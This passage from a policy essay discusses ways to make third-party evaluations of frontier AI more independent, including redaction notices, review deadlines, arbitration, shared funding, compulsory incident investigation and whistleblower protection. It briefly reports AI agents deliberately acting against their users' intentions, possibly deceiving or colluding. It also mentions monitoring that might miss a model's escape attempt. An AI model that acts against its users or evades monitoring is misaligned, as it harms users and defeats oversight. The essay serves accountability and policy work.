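These terms deal with most worries about security and trade secrets because the developer can still protect the details. They work less well when the conclusion is itself sensitive. For example, an evaluator might conclude that a company doesn't monitor its agents at night, which would help an attacker decide when to strike. The evaluator could immediately publish that the monitoring has a serious gap, then add the specifics after the developer has fixed it.

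Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. They propose this to stop auditors from fitting the criteria to the results, but it could also protect conclusions from the developer. Suppose an auditor and a developer agree in advance that the public report will say, on a scale from "yes" to "no", whether the developer's monitoring would catch a model's escape attempt. The developer then consents to publication before it knows whether the answer will embarrass it. The agreement would also have to cover any serious problems the auditor finds that nobody thought to ask about.

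This kind of right does little to address Cotra's concern, because readers could still receive a conclusion without the evidence behind it. It also doesn't answer Gyges's objection, because a developer that can't change a conclusion can decline the next assessment. SecureBio says it follows its principles in every model assessment, yet Anthropic had the right to veto SecureBio's July 2026 review of a risk report. SecureBio may not consider such a review a model assessment. Even so, an evaluator can insist on a voluntary standard only if it is willing to turn down work.

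### Compulsory notices of redactions

SecureBio's rules also require it to say whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions, as METR does when its agreements allow. If every evaluator had to publish such a notice, disclosing cuts would no longer make an evaluator look less independent than those that say nothing. Developers could no longer make cuts in secret, but they could still keep the removed content confidential. They would probably give up less under this proposal than under any of the others.

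The notices could easily become boilerplate. If every report ends with "redactions did not materially affect our conclusions", readers will stop noticing the sentence, and an evaluator that wants to avoid an argument will be tempted to use it. A better rule would require the evaluator to name each conclusion that depends on missing evidence. METR's November assessment came close to this with its table of redacted evidence.

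Brundage and colleagues would extend the idea to summaries by having the auditor attest that any summary a company publishes of its audit is fair. METR would then have had to decide whether OpenAI's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol report was fair, and readers could have noticed if METR declined to sign.

A notice can't help readers if the report is never published. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker showing each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. If it listed each assessment on the day it began, a developer could no longer withdraw from one unnoticed, and readers would know when a report was overdue. There is a precedent in medicine, where leading journals have refused since 2005 to publish trials that researchers didn't register at the start. The tracker could name the company and the subject of the assessment but not the model, since a developer might reasonably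 object to revealing that an unreleased model exists.

### Deadlines for company review

A developer with no deadline can block a report by never answering. Brundage and colleagues say that disputes should not significantly delay an audit, but they don't suggest a time limit. Other fields have set them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix one, then publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. American universities commonly give companies that sponsor research 30 to 60 days to look for confidential or patentable material. In both cases, the company's silence doesn't prevent publication.

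Such periods are too long for a finding that should inform a release. Suppose an evaluator receives a model three weeks before launch and tests it for two weeks. If the developer then has 30 days to review the report, the public won't see it until 23 days after the launch. A week would be more reasonable for factual errors and general conclusions, and METR gave the four companies in its pilot about that long. Instructions for getting around a safeguard could stay out of the report until the developer had fixed the problem.

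A short review deadline makes a developer more likely to overlook a real secret. It might also lead to more redactions, because lawyers who are short of time may cut any passage they are unsure about. Deadlines would therefore work best alongside a way to restore redacted passages later.

### Giving the full report to officials

Brundage and colleagues would give different readers different versions of an audit report. The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version, and the public would get a standard summary of the scope, the conclusions and how much assurance the audit provides. The level of assurance depends partly on how far the auditor relied on the company's word. At the highest of the four levels, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company,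 but Brundage and colleagues don't think anyone can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and give the Attorney General the full text on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

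Legislators can also demand a particular document without passing a new law. The journalist Kelsey Piper has called for a subpoena of Anthropic. In Britain, Liam Byrne's committee has asked the company to provide METR's full November assessment in confidence by 11 December. In his letter to White, Byrne says that Anthropic's refusal reinforces concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He has a point, because the worry about helping rivals is a weak reason to withhold the assessment from people who don't build AI and can keep it confidential.

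Confidentiality is harder to ensure in a legislature than in a regulator's office. A US congressional committee can promise it, but the Constitution protects members from lawsuits and prosecution over what they reveal in the course of legislative work. Legislators also can't subpoena a document unless they know it exists, so a subpoena doesn't help when a developer has ended an assessment in secret.

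Officials may also keep the findings to themselves. According to the newsletter *AI #172*, the US government told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing evaluations. An evaluator's warning could reach that centre intact but never reach customers. Confidential reporting gives a finding to someone with more authority than METR, which partly answers Gyges. It does less for Cotra, who wants scientists outside companies to examine the evidence.

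### A neutral judge of disputed redactions

Under current agreements, the developer normally has the final say on what counts as confidential. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputed redactions to arbitration at first, and to a standard-setting body once one exists. An arbitrator could read the passage and the developer's reasons in private, then allow the redaction, reject it, or propose wording that keeps the meaning without revealing confidential information. This process would have suited METR's small disagreements with Anthropic over redactions in the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

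The November assessment would have been a much harder case for an arbitrator, who would have had to decide whether evidence about research bottlenecks would help competitors more than it would help the public understand the risk. Few people know enough to judge that, and many who do have worked for a developer or own shares in one. A cautious arbitrator would also tend to side with the company, because publication, unlike redaction, can't be reversed. Arbitration would probably prevent flimsy redactions but release little of the evidence Cotra most wants to see.

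For the longer term, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees financial auditors. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards, and it could inspect auditors' work, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members so that no single government controlled it, and many of the members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Such a body could punish an evaluator that softened a conclusion to please a client, which few of the other proposals would do. But it would require legislation, and its founders would have to find staff who understand AI systems as well as the auditors they inspect do.

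### Choosing and paying evaluators

At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Hiring an outside evaluator only partly solves this if the company chooses and pays them. AEF-1 forbids payment that depends on the result, but Brundage and colleagues think this isn't enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on pleasing the client.

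Other proposals address auditors' ties to the companies they audit. An audit firm shouldn't depend on one client for a material share of its revenue, which other fields often define as 10% or 15%. Its lead auditors shouldn't own shares in a company they audit, and people who move between the firm and such a company should wait before working on an audit. Standard contracts are also proposed, to make it harder for companies to shop for lenient terms. The 10% limit would be difficult to apply now because there are so few frontier developers. If an evaluator had five clients that paid it equally, each would provide 20% of its revenue.

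Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. An evaluator would no longer depend on the company it was testing, but it would still depend on the industry as a whole. If the companies controlled the fund, they could favour lenient evaluators. A board from outside the industry, or a compulsory levy, would reduce that risk.

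If the fund also assigned evaluators, a developer could no longer choose a friendly one. Assignment was part of the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest, although the researchers could not separate its effect from that of the other changes. AI developers have more reason to object than factory owners did, because an assigned evaluator would see some of their most valuable secrets and may also work for a rival. Letting a developer reject one or two candidates for stated reasons would help, as long as it couldn't keep rejecting candidates until it got the one it wanted.

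Even with a fund, evaluators would depend on developers for access unless access were compulsory or companies had a strong reason to grant it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. That would give many developers a reason to cooperate, but not those that don't sell to governments.

### Compulsory investigation of incidents

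On 28 July 2026, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, a framework covering the questions an investigation should answer, the access it might need and how to share the findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work.

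Investigators would find out what the agents did, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, for example a stage of training that rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address it. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It says a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

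METR's own investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this because OpenAI had limited the scope and deactivated the main model. A law based on METR's framework could let investigators set the scope and require the company to keep a copy of the model for them to run in isolation.

METR asked companies to do this voluntarily. Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A year earlier, the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a more forceful bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they take part, with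 fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill comes closer than any voluntary scheme to the authority Gyges wants, but government officials would control what the public learns.

A compulsory scheme would also need a threshold for investigating incidents. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If three people spent six weeks on each, the work would take about 18 years of one person's working time, so investigators would have to pick the most serious cases. A company that made this choice itself could avoid an investigation by describing an incident as minor. It may also not know at first that it has anything to report. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

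### Protecting evaluators and staff who speak

A right to publish is of little use to an evaluator who can't afford to defend it in court. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company could sue an auditor over an honest report that damaged its sales or share price. They recommend a "safe harbour", a legal protection for people who test in good faith and follow set rules, such as disclosing flaws responsibly. It would also prevent developers from suspending these testers' accounts. Developers could promise much of this in their contracts now. Brundage and colleagues warn against blanket immunity, which might leave nobody liable when an audit misses a serious danger.

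*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) focuses on researchers who find flaws in AI products without any agreement with the developer. It proposes standard flaw reports, a programme at each company to receive them and legally protect the sender, and better ways of sharing reports among the companies and others affected. Sharing is important because an attack that works on one company's model may also work on another's. A researcher who never signed a nondisclosure agreement doesn't need the developer's approval to publish, so this approach avoids the contractual veto. But these researchers can't examine unreleased models or internal monitoring, and developers would have to sort through many weak reports to find the serious ones.

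The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would forbid companies from retaliating against current and former employees and contractors who report certain dangers to federal officials, Congress or their own superiors. It would protect people who report that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company has broken no law. This would fill a gap that *A Right to Warn* had pointed out. Companies could not use employment agreements to make people waive these rights, and a worker who won a case could get their job back with double back pay.

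The bill protects reports to officials but not leaks to the press, which addresses much of developers' reasonable worry that a disgruntled employee would pass on trade secrets. It is less clear that the bill's wording would help an employee who saw an evaluation report softened, because the employee would have to connect the edit to a specific danger. That would be easier if a manager had deleted a warning about a weapon than if a lawyer had changed "hid" to "did not mention".

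It's also doubtful whether the bill would protect METR's staff, since METR takes no payment from developers and its employees may not count as the developers' contractors. They could learn as much about a dangerous model as the company's own engineers but have less protection if they warned a regulator. Congress could fix this by extending the bill to outside evaluators and their employees, and by stating that no nondisclosure agreement can prevent them from reporting such a danger to the government.
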